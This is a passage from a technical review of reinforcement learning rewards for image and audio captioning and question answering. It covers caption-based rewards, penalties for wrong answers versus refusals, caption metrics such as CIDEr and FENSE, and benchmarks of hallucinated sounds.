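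In their method, the model writes a plan of where to look, a caption of the relevant regions, its reasoning and then its answer. A separate language model receives only the caption and the question. If this second model answers correctly, the vision-language model gets an additional reward for the caption. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) had already used a similar test, in which the model being trained answers from its own description. CapRL applies the idea to captioning as a separate task.

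This reward checks only the details needed to answer the question. If the question is how many chairs stand around a table and the answer is four, "some chairs" fails, but "four chairs and a sleeping cat" passes even if there is no cat. A poor caption can also earn the reward when the language model can guess the answer from the question.

Pan and colleagues made two other changes, one of which was to select the training questions. They had the model answer each question 64 times and kept the half with the most variable rewards. For a right-or-wrong reward, the variance is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of correct answers, so a question the model gets right 32 times out of 64 has a variance of 0.25, and one it gets right 62 times has a variance of 0.03. With groups of eight answers, the first question would almost always give GRPO the unequal rewards it needs, while the second would do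 so only about 22% of the time. Pan and colleagues also argue that too many easy questions make the model overconfident, because each reward raises the probability of an answer that was already likely.

The other change, conflict regularization, controls how much training on one example affects the model's answers on another. An update that makes the model more likely to answer "red" about one picture can also make "red" more likely for an unrelated picture. The size of this effect depends on how closely the two examples' gradients align, a measure called the neural tangent kernel. Pan and colleagues approximate it with the cosine similarity of the gradients at the model's last layer. An extra loss pushes pairs apart if their similarity is above a threshold and pulls them together if it is below, since some sharing between examples is useful. A threshold of 0.54 worked best.

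In the table, MMVU tests video understanding and VideoHallucer tests hallucination about videos. The last four versions each lack one part of the full method.

| Version | MMVU | VideoHallucer | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 62.1 | 42.3 | 83.6 |
| Full method | 65.6 | 50.8 | 88.7 |
| No caption | 62.6 | 47.6 | 85.2 |
| Caption, but no reward for it | 63.3 | 48.6 | 86.6 |
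| No question selection | 64.3 | 49.4 | 87.5 |
| No conflict regularization | 63.8 | 48.3 | 86.8 |

No single part of the method accounted for most of the improvement. Removing the caption lowered scores the most, by 3.2 points on VideoHallucer and 3.5 on POPE, but about a third of that drop came from not writing a caption at all. Removing only the caption reward lowered scores by 2.2 and 2.1 points, about as much as removing conflict regularization (2.5 and 1.9). Without a caption, the method still beat ordinary GRPO by 5.3 points on VideoHallucer, more than half of the full method's 8.5-point lead. These differences have no error estimates, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain.

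The caption reward rose steadily in training on questions of medium difficulty but stayed low on hard ones, where the descriptions presumably most need to improve. Both hallucination tests consist of questions, so they don't test the captions themselves.

### Training on false descriptions

*MIRA* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to recover when it misreads the image. It inserts a false description into the model's own output and rewards the model for still reaching the right answer.

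To make a training example, the model first describes what the image shows that is relevant to the question. GPT-5.4 then changes some details to plausible but false ones and keeps a list of the changes. In one example, the altered text misstates the relationship between two resistors in a circuit diagram. To ensure that the changes affect the answer, Yin and colleagues keep an example only if a text-only model answers correctly from the original description and wrongly from the altered one.

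In training, the altered description stands at the start of the reply, as if the model had just written it. In half of the outputs for each question, a sentence such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image" follows. GRPO can then compare outputs that had this prompt to reconsider with outputs that did not. The training updates leave out the planted words, because the model didn't choose them. The reward is

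$$R = 0.4\, r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{cor}}\, r_{\text{format}}\, r_{\text{acc}},$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $r_{\text{cor}}$ is the share of planted errors that the output explicitly rejects and corrects, according to a judge model. The last term counts only when the answer is right, so a model can't earn it with empty self-criticism. About one training example in three has a planted description.

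On four visual maths tests, the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 50.2% to 57.2%. Ordinary GRPO reached 55.6%, so the deception added only 1.6 points. The ablation shows that the result depends heavily on the prompt to reconsider.

| Training | Average on four maths tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.6 |
| False descriptions, no prompt to reconsider | 55.1 |
| Prompt in all outputs | 55.8 |
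| Prompt in half of the outputs | 56.7 |
| Prompt in half, plus correction reward (MIRA) | 57.2 |

False descriptions alone did not help. Yin and colleagues found that without the prompt, the model tended to ignore the planted text and go straight to an answer, which the answer reward does not penalize. They also offer an explanation for MIRA's gain that does not depend on the model learning to check images. Planted errors make easy questions harder, so fewer groups consist entirely of correct answers and more groups contribute to training. Pan and colleagues' question selection has a similar effect.

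On HallusionBench, MIRA scored 69.8%, compared with 65.7% for the original model and 67.0% to 68.7% for seven other models trained with reinforcement learning. On FREAK, another visual benchmark, MIRA scored 30.6%, barely above the original model's 30.0%, though six of the seven other models scored below the original. Yin and colleagues give no scores for ordinary GRPO on these two tests, so it is unclear how much of the HallusionBench gain is due to the false descriptions.

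When a false description preceded the answer, the trained model was right 50.7% of the time, up from 19.5% for the original model. Its accuracy on normal inputs rose almost as much, from 43.5% to 68.7%, so a large part of the improvement was general. On MathVerse, it wrongly "corrected" itself in 42 of 3,940 responses, compared with 12 after ordinary GRPO, although its overall accuracy was still higher.

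### When guessing stops paying

None of these methods gives the model a reason to admit that it can't tell. Under the usual answer reward, a refusal and a wrong answer both earn 0, while a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 on average. If a wrong answer instead costs $p$, the guess earns $0.25 - 0.75p$, which is negative once $p$ exceeds 1/3. In general, a model that is right with probability $q$ gains by answering only if

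$$q - (1 - q)\,p > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{p}{1 + p}.$$

A penalty just above 1/3 deters only blind guesses. A model that can rule out two of the four options is right half the time, so it still gains by guessing until the penalty reaches 1. With penalties of 3 and 9, a model gains by answering only if its probability of being right is above 75% and 90%, respectively. The same arithmetic applies to a description, where declining to answer means leaving a claim out. The 75% threshold that Schwartz and colleagues use for asserting a finding in an X-ray report corresponds to a penalty of 3.

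*TruthRL* (2025), a study of text models, penalizes wrong answers by 1 and explains the effect on GRPO. Suppose a group contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know". With the usual reward, all four outputs get 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73. If the other three answers are correct, the refusal gets an advantage of −1.73.

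In groups like these, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The size matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and refusals together. The threshold above is therefore only a rough guide to what a model trained with GRPO will do.

GRPO also can't reinforce refusals that never occur, and vision-language models seldom refuse unless prompted to. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that three leading models rarely refused under standard prompts. They tended to refuse when the image or text was missing, but tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), the medical model MedGemma diagnosed a skin disease in 88% of 200 images in which a mask hid the lesion. Asking it to describe the image before answering raised its refusal rate from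 12% to 72% without any training.

### Vision-language models trained to refuse

A 2025 contest run by Meta gave several teams a direct incentive to train their models to decline questions. The questions were about photographs, many of them taken with wearable cameras, and a correct answer earned one point while a wrong one lost a point. *CRAG-MM* (2025), which presents the benchmark, tested the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with a prompt that encouraged it to say "I don't know" when unsure. The model answered 28.2% of the questions correctly and 32.8% wrongly, for a score of −4.6, which is lower than the zero it would have received for declining every question.

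*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that won first place in one of the three tasks and second in the other two. The team used next-word training, DPO and GRPO to teach a Llama vision model to refuse. The GRPO reward was $k$ for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the probability of being correct is above $1/(1+k)$. They call the process "tricky and highly unstable" and relied on selecting and combining the best of many trained versions. They don't report what GRPO contributed, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty by itself.

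*A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that left 71.1% of the questions in this contest's first task unanswered, while every competitor on the leaderboard left more than 80% unanswered. The system scored 52% higher than the runner-up in the manual evaluation. The other systems may have refused too often, or this one may have been able to answer more questions correctly.

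The downside of refusal is clearer in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026), although its methods are supervised and preference training, with no sampled rewards. Song, Hu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 each factual question ten times and called a question "known" if at least seven answers were right. Training then favoured the correct answer for known questions and "I don't know" for the rest. ORPO combines next-word training with preference pairs. On 3,000 test questions, 60% of them known, the seven-billion-parameter model gave these results without any instruction to refuse.

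| Training | Correct answers (%) | Unknown questions refused (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 |
| Next word | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 |

All the figures are shares of the whole test set, so the middle column can reach at most 40%. Next-word training has the highest sum, but the model lost a quarter of its correct answers. With DPO, the model kept its correct answers but refused few of the unknown questions. The sum counts a proper refusal as much as a correct answer, though a user might value them differently. The remaining responses include both wrong answers and needless refusals, which these figures do not separate.

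*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) measures needless refusals to answer questions about videos. A model fine-tuned to refuse when the evidence was incomplete refused 10.7% of the answerable questions, up from 0.6% before fine-tuning. It also refused 84.6% of the questions for which the video offered enough clues for a reasonable guess. When the training examples included appropriate guesses, these rates were 7.1% and 47.1%, and the model still refused more than 92% of the questions it had no basis to answer. Models may therefore need more options than answering or refusing.

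### How large a penalty

Experiments that vary the penalty have mostly used text models. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models on logic puzzles and found that they answered readily when the penalty was low and cautiously when it was high. At each level of risk, the best model was the one trained with the matching penalty.

A penalty can also be far too high. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compared several penalties for training a model that was initially right about 70% of the time when it answered. When the penalty required 75% accuracy, the model kept answering 94% of the problems, because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. When the penalty required 90%, the model stopped answering before it became accurate enough. Two runs with this higher penalty ended with the model refusing at least 99% of the problems, including every problem that the original model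 had solved in all eight attempts. A model that never answers gets no reward for improved accuracy, so further training can't lead it to start answering again.

In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) avoid a fixed penalty by training a text model to state its confidence and letting the user decide when to accept an answer. Earlier rewards pushed the stated confidence towards 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Their method pools the answers to many questions, finds the confidence level above which the error rate stays within a chosen limit, and rewards correct answers with confidence above that level and wrong answers with confidence below it. On maths problems, the model could answer 42.4% of questions with at most 5% errors, compared with 0.8% under an earlier reward. They mention visual assistance for blind people as a possible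 use, but their experiments involve no images.

A model can wrongly refuse a request about an image because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but misjudged what it could conclude. A single reward for the refusal doesn't distinguish these cases. *HumblePRM* (2026) trains a reward model on 3,000 examples with separate labels for perception, for the judgment of whether the evidence is sufficient, and for the response. *Learning to Refuse* (2025) applies a related idea to requests to find a moment in a video. It pairs each video with a matching request and a very similar one that doesn't match, so a model that refuses everything fails on half of the requests. The target refusal explains the mismatch.

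## Audio captioning and audio question answering

Research on sound followed research on images by a few years and repeated several of its results. Around 2020, developers of audio-captioning models adopted SCST and evaluation metrics from image captioning, and scores rose but the captions got worse. In 2025, developers began rewarding models for correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose, but models could learn to make much of this gain without any audio. When a question presupposes a sound that is not in the recording, most audio-language models still answer as if it were there.

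### Caption metrics as rewards

Mei, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *An Encoder-Decoder Based Audio Captioning System With Transfer and Reinforcement Learning*, used Clotho, a collection of 15- to 30-second recordings with five human captions each. They trained a model to predict the next word and then applied SCST with CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr rose from 0.421 to 0.452, as did all the other metrics they computed, including SPICE (0.120 to 0.131) and METEOR (0.172 to 0.186).

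The captions often became ungrammatical. Before SCST, the model described one recording as "a crowd of people are talking and cheering". Afterwards it wrote "a crowd of people are talking and in the background". Another caption became "a guitar is being played on a guitar in the background". The model had learned to add "in the background" because the phrase raised its reward. The phrase appeared in its captions for 155 of the 1,045 test recordings before SCST and for 765 afterwards. The human captions use it for only 302 recordings, so the model added it for at least 463 recordings where none of the five reference captions contains it.

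CIDEr probably encourages this because the phrase matches a reference for nearly three recordings in ten and brings a short caption closer to the usual length. Rennie and colleagues fix broken endings by counting the end of the sentence as a word, but that would not help much here, because "A machine is running and a in the background" is broken in the middle and ends the way many references do.

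It is less clear whether the captions became less faithful. The phrase "in the background" can be false, but it doesn't name a new sound. In two of Mei and colleagues' five examples, SCST even removed a detail that would be hard to hear: a car "with the windows open" and a guitar played "with a stick". They chose the examples to illustrate faulty grammar, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

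### FENSE

*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the CIDEr metric scores a caption with an invented sound higher than a correct one. The reference caption, written by a person, is "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background". The caption "Young woman speaking with crinkling noise" is correct but shares few words with the reference, and it scores 0.11. "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking" invents the wind and omits the paper, yet it scores 0.41. Adding the meaningless words "and in the" to the end of that caption raises its score to 0.64.

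Zhou and colleagues' own metric, FENSE, has two parts. Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors, measures how close the caption $c$ is in meaning to each of its $m$ references $s_j$. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the caption is faulty, and above 0.9 the score drops to a tenth:

$$\text{FENSE}(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(e(c), e(s_j)\big) \times \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } p_{\text{error}}(c) > 0.9 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

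Here $e$ is the sentence vector. To train the classifier, the researchers damaged correct captions in five ways they had noticed in real output, such as breaking off after "and a" or repeating an event ("music plays followed by music playing"). On 723 captions written by models, 96.8% of the captions the classifier flagged were faulty, and it flagged 76.4% of the faulty ones.

To compare metrics, four raters judged 3,421 pairs of captions, each pair describing the same recording, and chose the better caption based on accuracy and fluency. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each metric matched the raters' choice. AudioCaps is a larger collection of ten-second recordings.

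| Metric | AudioCaps, all pairs | AudioCaps, both by models | Clotho, all pairs | Clotho, both by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 59.7 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 48.9 |
| CIDEr | 71.0 | 61.2 | 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Sentence-BERT alone | 79.6 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 66.9 |
| FENSE | 85.3 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 72.8 |

SPICE did no better than chance when models wrote both captions, which is the comparison that matters for training. *ACES* (2024) likewise found, on the same pairs, that metrics based on sentence vectors beat SPIDEr. FENSE's lead over Sentence-BERT may be somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the five faults by reading the output of the same systems that supplied the test captions. *BRACE* (2025) also points out that those systems are now old.

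When people ranked captions from four systems on Clotho, a system trained with reinforcement learning came last, below one with the same architecture trained without it. The top system reuses the human caption of the most similar training recording. The FENSE metric produced the same ranking, while SPICE placed the reused captions last. This is direct evidence that people liked the captions less after reinforcement learning, but the raters judged accuracy and fluency together, so it does not show that the model invented more.

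FENSE does not process the recording either. If a caption adds a faint siren to an otherwise matching description, its sentence vector may barely change. CLAPScore compares a caption directly with the sound, much as CLIP does with an image, and *BRACE* includes a test of whether it detects hallucinated content.

### The DCASE challenge changes its metric

In 2021, DCASE, an annual sound recognition competition, evaluated captions with image captioning metrics. By 2023 it ranked entries by SPIDEr-FL, which is SPIDEr with a penalty for captions that an error detector flags. Two of that year's entries, both 219-million-parameter models from Hanyang University, show the penalty's effect. Only one of them was trained further with CIDEr as its reward.

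| Training | CIDEr | SPIDEr | SPIDEr-FL | Sentence-BERT | FENSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 0.486 | 0.312 | 0.308 | 0.527 | 0.521 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.520 | 0.330 | 0.229 | 0.522 | 0.362 |

The gap between the last two columns gives a rough idea of how many captions were faulty. If flagged captions are otherwise typical, flagging a share $f$ of the captions multiplies the average by $1 - 0.9f$, so $f$ is about 1% for the first model and 34% for the second. Similarity in meaning did not improve, so the whole gain in CIDEr came from wording, and it came with broken grammar in about a third of the captions.

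The team's best entry combined models from before and after reinforcement learning. It had the highest SPIDEr of any entry, 0.344, but the penalty cut this to 0.315 and it finished second, behind a system with no reinforcement learning.

In 2024 DCASE ranked entries by FENSE. The winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, scored 0.554, compared with 0.510 for the organisers' baseline. On CIDEr-D the winner scored 0.344 and the baseline scored 0.442, so the winning team would have come last under the old metric.

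### Rewarding the right option

In *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning* (March 2025), Li, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train R1-AQA from Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model with about eight billion parameters. They trained it on about 38,000 multiple-choice questions from AVQA, a collection of questions about videos, after changing the word "video" to "audio". The model answered each question eight times, and each answer earned one point for the correct option and one for the required format.

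The table gives Li and colleagues' results on MMAU test-mini, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. People score 82.2% on it. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.2 |
| Supervised, all weights | 51.8 |
| Supervised, LoRA | 56.4 |
| GRPO, reasoning written out | 61.1 |
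| GRPO, answer only | 64.5 |

Other researchers list slightly different figures, 65.6% for R1-AQA and 52.7% for a rerun of the untrained model, which is still a gain of about 13 points. The model scored 3.4 points lower when asked to write out its reasoning than when it gave only the answer.

A rerun by Sheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Think Smart, Not Hard*, makes the comparison with supervised training look less decisive. They trained the same model on AVQA and on a set nearly twice as large that adds other tasks, such as sound classification. The model wrote out its reasoning in these GRPO runs.

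| Training questions | Weights trained | Supervised (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVQA | All | 58.8 | 65.2 |
| AVQA | LoRA | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Larger set | All | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Larger set | LoRA | 66.2 | 61.7 |

GRPO clearly outperformed supervised training when all the weights were trainable. With LoRA, it had no clear advantage on AVQA and did worse on the larger set, where supervised training gave the best score in the table. Sheng and colleagues' supervised models also scored four to seven points higher on AVQA than Li and colleagues' had, so part of the gap Li and colleagues reported came from a weak supervised baseline.

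Sheng and colleagues found almost no overall difference between versions with and without written reasoning. The version with written reasoning scored 1.1 points higher on the hard questions. They take this as a sign that such questions need reasoning, but the gap amounts to two or three questions on this test.

### Training without sound

In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this improvement depends on the audio. They trained two models with GRPO in three ways: on AVQA with its recordings, on AVQA without them, and on ARC-Easy, a text-only set of school science questions. They then tested each version on MMAU test-mini with and without the recordings.

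| Model and training | Tested with sound (%) | Tested without sound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, none | 52.7 | 30.5 |
| AVQA with sound | 63.2 | 44.6 |
| AVQA, text only | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| ARC-Easy, text only | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, none | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| AVQA with sound | 68.6 | 51.7 |
| AVQA, text only | 65.6 | 49.2 |
| ARC-Easy, text only | 68.2 | 51.7 |

Training only on text science questions produced 71% of the gain from training on real recordings for Qwen2-Audio and 85% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a newer model that also handles images and video. This resembles the results of training on blank images. Training on AVQA questions without their sound did not work for Qwen2.5-Omni, perhaps because many of them, unlike the science questions, make little sense as text alone.

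Rouditchenko and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improved the models' reasoning in text. The last column fits that conclusion, but GRPO may instead have taught the models to settle on one option, which any multiple-choice training would do. The usual scoring looks for the correct option's wording in the reply. Before GRPO, Qwen2-Audio scored 30.5% without sound, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and some of its failures may have been replies that didn't settle on an option.

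Training did not make the models depend more on the sound. Access to the recording added 22.2 points to Qwen2-Audio's score before training and 18.6 after training with sound, compared with 16.6 and 16.9 for Qwen2.5-Omni. A smaller gain does not prove that a model uses the sound less, because the recording can't improve its score on questions it can now answer from the text alone.

The best Omni-R1 model reached 71.3% accuracy on MMAU after training on questions that ChatGPT wrote from another model's captions. Rouditchenko and colleagues noticed that these captions sometimes describe music that isn't in the recording, and that a question could then be about that music. For such a question, the hallucinated answer is marked correct, and the model is rewarded for giving it. Accuracy on MMAU rose despite the caption errors.

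### Choosing questions that need the sound

He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, measure the dependence for each question separately. They replace the recording with 30 seconds of silence and define the contribution of the audio as

$$AC = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct with the recording}] - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct with silence}].$$

A value of 1 means the model needed the recording to answer correctly. A value of 0 means it was either right both times or wrong both times, and a value of −1 means the recording misled it.

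When given silence instead of the recordings, five models averaged 49.8% on MMAU test-mini, about twice the accuracy expected from guessing. The five included Qwen2-Audio and R1-AQA, which is Qwen2-Audio after reinforcement learning. Between these two, accuracy on silence rose from 38.8% to 50.0% on MMAU and from 35.3% to 42.7% on MMSU, a speech benchmark. The rise on MMAU was nearly as large as the rise with real recordings.

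He and colleagues then built AudioMCQ, a set of 571,118 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from existing captions and answers. They instructed the model to write questions that nobody could answer without listening. To check, they had three models answer every question with silence in place of the audio, and called the audio contribution "weak" if at least two were right. This happened for 54.8% of the questions. Three independent guesses among four options would include at least two correct answers 16% of the time, so luck explains some of this result but not most of it. The share of questions with a weak audio contribution was lowest, 26.7%, for questions about when sounds occur, and highest, 75.5%, for questions from a dataset designed to test reasoning about audio.

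GRPO training used the "strong" questions. All the models below are versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. The MMAU scores are for a revised edition of test-mini, so they are not comparable with those above. MMAR is another audio reasoning benchmark.

| Supervised stage, then GRPO stage | MMAU (%) | MMAR (%) | MMSU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| No supervised stage, GRPO on all questions | 78.1 | 63.0 | 70.2 |
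| Mixed, then mixed | 74.2 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| Mixed, then strong | 76.4 | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| Weak, then strong | 78.2 | 65.3 | 69.3 |

After the same supervised stage, GRPO on strong questions beat GRPO on mixed ones by 2.1 to 2.5 points. MMSU has 5,000 questions, so its difference is the most reliable of the three. The MMAU difference is the least reliable, because He and colleagues chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its score on a reshuffled copy of the same questions.

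They also tested the models on only the "strong" benchmark questions, which at most one of the three models had answered correctly when given silence. Training with GRPO on mixed questions sometimes made the model worse at these, while training with GRPO on strong questions made it better. As in Ye and colleagues' plots, the model learned more about its input from the same reward when it needed the input to earn that reward.

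### From multiple choice to description

A model can score higher on multiple-choice questions without describing audio better. In *AudSemThinker*, Wijngaard, Formisano and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Omni with GRPO on about 140,000 multiple-choice questions, rewarding the correct option, the required format and reasoning of about 25 words. They avoided captions because a program cannot easily verify them. The score on MMAU test-mini rose from 65.6% to 66.7%, which could be due to chance. All six scores fell on open tasks, where a Llama 3 model grades the response against a reference. On AudioCaps recordings, the captioning score fell from 52.0 to 44.1 and the score on open questions fell from 59.6 to 54.2.

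The reward doesn't account for all of that. The judge received the entire output, including the reasoning, and a reference-based judge may mark down a correct description because it differs from the reference. A version trained with supervision on a mixture of captions and questions from the same dataset also scored only 44.8 on AudioCaps captions, although it improved on the open questions. The dataset's caption style probably lowered the caption scores of both versions. The scores also don't separate invented sounds from omitted ones.

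*ATTEST* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to long recordings, where a model has to describe each event and give its start and end times. One of its evaluation metrics extends FENSE to this task. Each reference event receives the FENSE score of its matching description if the two time spans overlap enough, and zero otherwise, and the metric is the average over reference events. Missed events therefore lower the score, but invented events do not affect it. A model that describes four real events and adds six imaginary ones can score the same as one that stops after four. *ATTEST* also reports F1 for detected events, which falls with each false one. A reward built from the FENSE average alone would not penalize invented events, which is the opposite flaw to that of $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$, which does not penalize omissions.

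### Questions about absent sounds

None of the accuracy figures above measures how often a model hallucinates. A direct way to test this is to ask the model about absent sounds, as POPE does with objects. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, used about 30,000 questions of the form "Is there a sound of a dog in the audio?", half of them about absent sounds. On the easiest version, where the absent sounds are random, Qwen2-Audio, the base model for R1-AQA, answered "yes" 82.6% of the time, even when instructed to focus on the audio. Its accuracy was 59.4%, which implies that it answered "yes" to about 73% of the questions about absent sounds and "no" to about 8% of those about present sounds.

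Much of this is a bias that can be weakened without training. Hsu and colleagues run the model on both the recording and silence, and favour words that are more probable with the recording. By the same calculation, the model then wrongly answered "yes" for 33% of the absent sounds and "no" for 14% of the present ones. But when the absent sounds were ones that often accompany those in the recording, accuracy stayed at about 46%, because the model answered "no" more often without getting any better at telling which sounds were present.

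*Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds questions that assume the absent sound is present. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers no when asked directly whether seagulls are audible in a recording of waves, but it describes the seagulls when asked how far away they seem to be. A judge model, which agreed with people in 92.4% of 200 cases, decides whether each response accepts the false premise. Over the whole test, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 11% of unrelated absent sounds when asked about them directly and 60% when the question assumed they were present.

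R1-AQA was the worst of six models on direct questions, accepting 72% of the unrelated sounds and 80% of the plausible ones. Seth and colleagues did not test Qwen2-Audio, so their results don't provide a before-and-after comparison. Hsu and colleagues' figure of 73% for Qwen2-Audio comes from different questions, but it suggests that R1-AQA's tendency to accept such sounds came from Qwen2-Audio, and that the training that added 13 points on MMAU did little to reduce it. That would be unsurprising, because a multiple-choice question about a recording nearly always has a correct option, so the model is almost never rewarded for rejecting a question's premise.

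Seth and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni with DPO on 120,000 pairs of responses, many of them about absent sounds. The table gives the percentage of false premises that the model accepted. The middle column is for the model without this training, prompted to think step by step.

| Question | Original | Step by step | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, unrelated sound | 23.6 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
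| Direct, plausible sound | 28.3 | 21.6 | 33.2 |
| Assumed, unrelated sound | 68.7 | 82.9 | 39.0 |
| Assumed, plausible sound | 79.2 | 86.9 | 40.2 |

DPO nearly halved hallucinations on questions that assume a sound is present, while step-by-step reasoning made them more common. But the DPO-trained model did slightly worse than the original on direct questions about plausible sounds, where it has to use the audio because neither the wording nor the scene reveals the answer. DPO may have trained the model to reject the assumption in the first kind of question more than to check the recording.

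In a harder version, a synthetic voice at the start of the recording mentions hearing a sound that is not there, such as a dog barking. When asked to describe everything in the recording, the original model accepted plausible false sounds 94.6% of the time, and the trained model 67.8%. For unrelated sounds, the rate stayed at 69%. The training pairs included ordinary questions about real sounds so that the model would not learn to deny everything. But all the reported rates are for absent sounds, so a model that had also begun to deny real ones would score just as well.

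## From 2025: scoring a caption by the questions it can answer

Wijngaard and colleagues left captions out of their reinforcement learning because a program cannot easily verify them. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) checks image captions indirectly. Its model writes a caption, and a language model that never receives the image answers multiple-choice questions from that caption. The share of correct answers is the reward. If the question is "What color is the frisbee?" and the caption mentions a red frisbee, the language model can choose "red". The model's captions contain much more usable information than before training, but the reward rarely penalizes a false detail.

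### Questions that need the image

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, wrote five questions for each image in a collection of photographs, charts and documents. A language model can answer some of these questions from general knowledge or hints in the wording, so they would reward any caption. Xing and colleagues therefore had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, try every question four times with the image and without it. They kept the questions it usually got right with the image but wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. In a comparison with 20,000 examples, training on the discarded questions lowered the average score by only 1.1 points. Xing and colleagues note that their strict filter also removed questions that could rarely be answered without the image.

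The filter used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model that Xing and colleagues then trained, so most of the surviving questions concern details that the model could already recognize. Training could teach it to include more of these details in its captions, but gave it little practice at recognizing others.

The training method is GRPO with the usual drift penalty. For each caption $c$, a small text model, Qwen2.5-3B, answers $N$ questions drawn from that image's set, and the reward is

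$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ is correct}].$$

The options appear in a new order each time because the text model favours certain positions. With a single draw per caption, this bias makes the reward noisy. The captioner trained with one draw averaged 47.3 on five tests, compared with 48.4 for four draws and 48.3 for eight.

### What the captions were good for

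Xing and colleagues evaluated the resulting model, CapRL-3B, with Prism, a test in which a text model answers benchmark questions from captions alone. The last row of the table shows the same base model trained on overall quality scores assigned by Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Captioner | ChartQA | InfoVQA | MMStar | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
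| CapRL-3B | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| 3B trained on a judge's scores | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 42.5 |

On Prism, CapRL-3B matched a model with 24 times as many parameters. But Prism is essentially the training reward with new questions, and the text model that answers them is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. The tie shows that the two models' captions are equally useful to that text model, but it doesn't show that the two models perceive images equally well.

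A more independent test used the captions as training data. Xing and colleagues rewrote the captions of two existing datasets with CapRL-3B, kept the images the same, and trained vision-language models on the old and new versions. The new captions raised the average score over 12 benchmarks from 56.7 to 58.7 for one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 for the other. So the captions are useful for more than scoring well on the reward, though neither test measures how many of their statements are false.

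### The price of a false detail

Suppose the model could add one more detail, which is true with probability $q$, and a question concerns that detail with probability $\pi$. If the caption leaves the detail out, the text model has to guess, and is right with probability $g$, about 0.25 with four options. If the caption includes it, the text model is right when the detail is. The expected reward per question therefore changes by

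$$\pi\,(q - g).$$

The guess raises the expected reward whenever it is more than 25% likely to be true. This threshold is much lower than under $1 - \text{CHAIR}_i$, where the probability that a new object is present has to exceed the caption's current precision. If no question concerns the detail, $\pi$ is zero and a false statement does not lower the reward.

As with Pan and colleagues' caption reward, an invented object will often fall into this gap, because a model that has the image writes the questions, and most of them are about things that are there. The filter widens the gap because it removed most questions about details the captioner could not make out, which are the details it is most likely to invent.

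Long captions go unpenalized for the same reason. The captioner never receives the questions, so the safest way to answer them is to mention everything. In one experiment, a single question per image raised the average on five tests from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions raised it only to 48.5. The method therefore needs few questions, but a single question leaves nearly everything in a caption unchecked.

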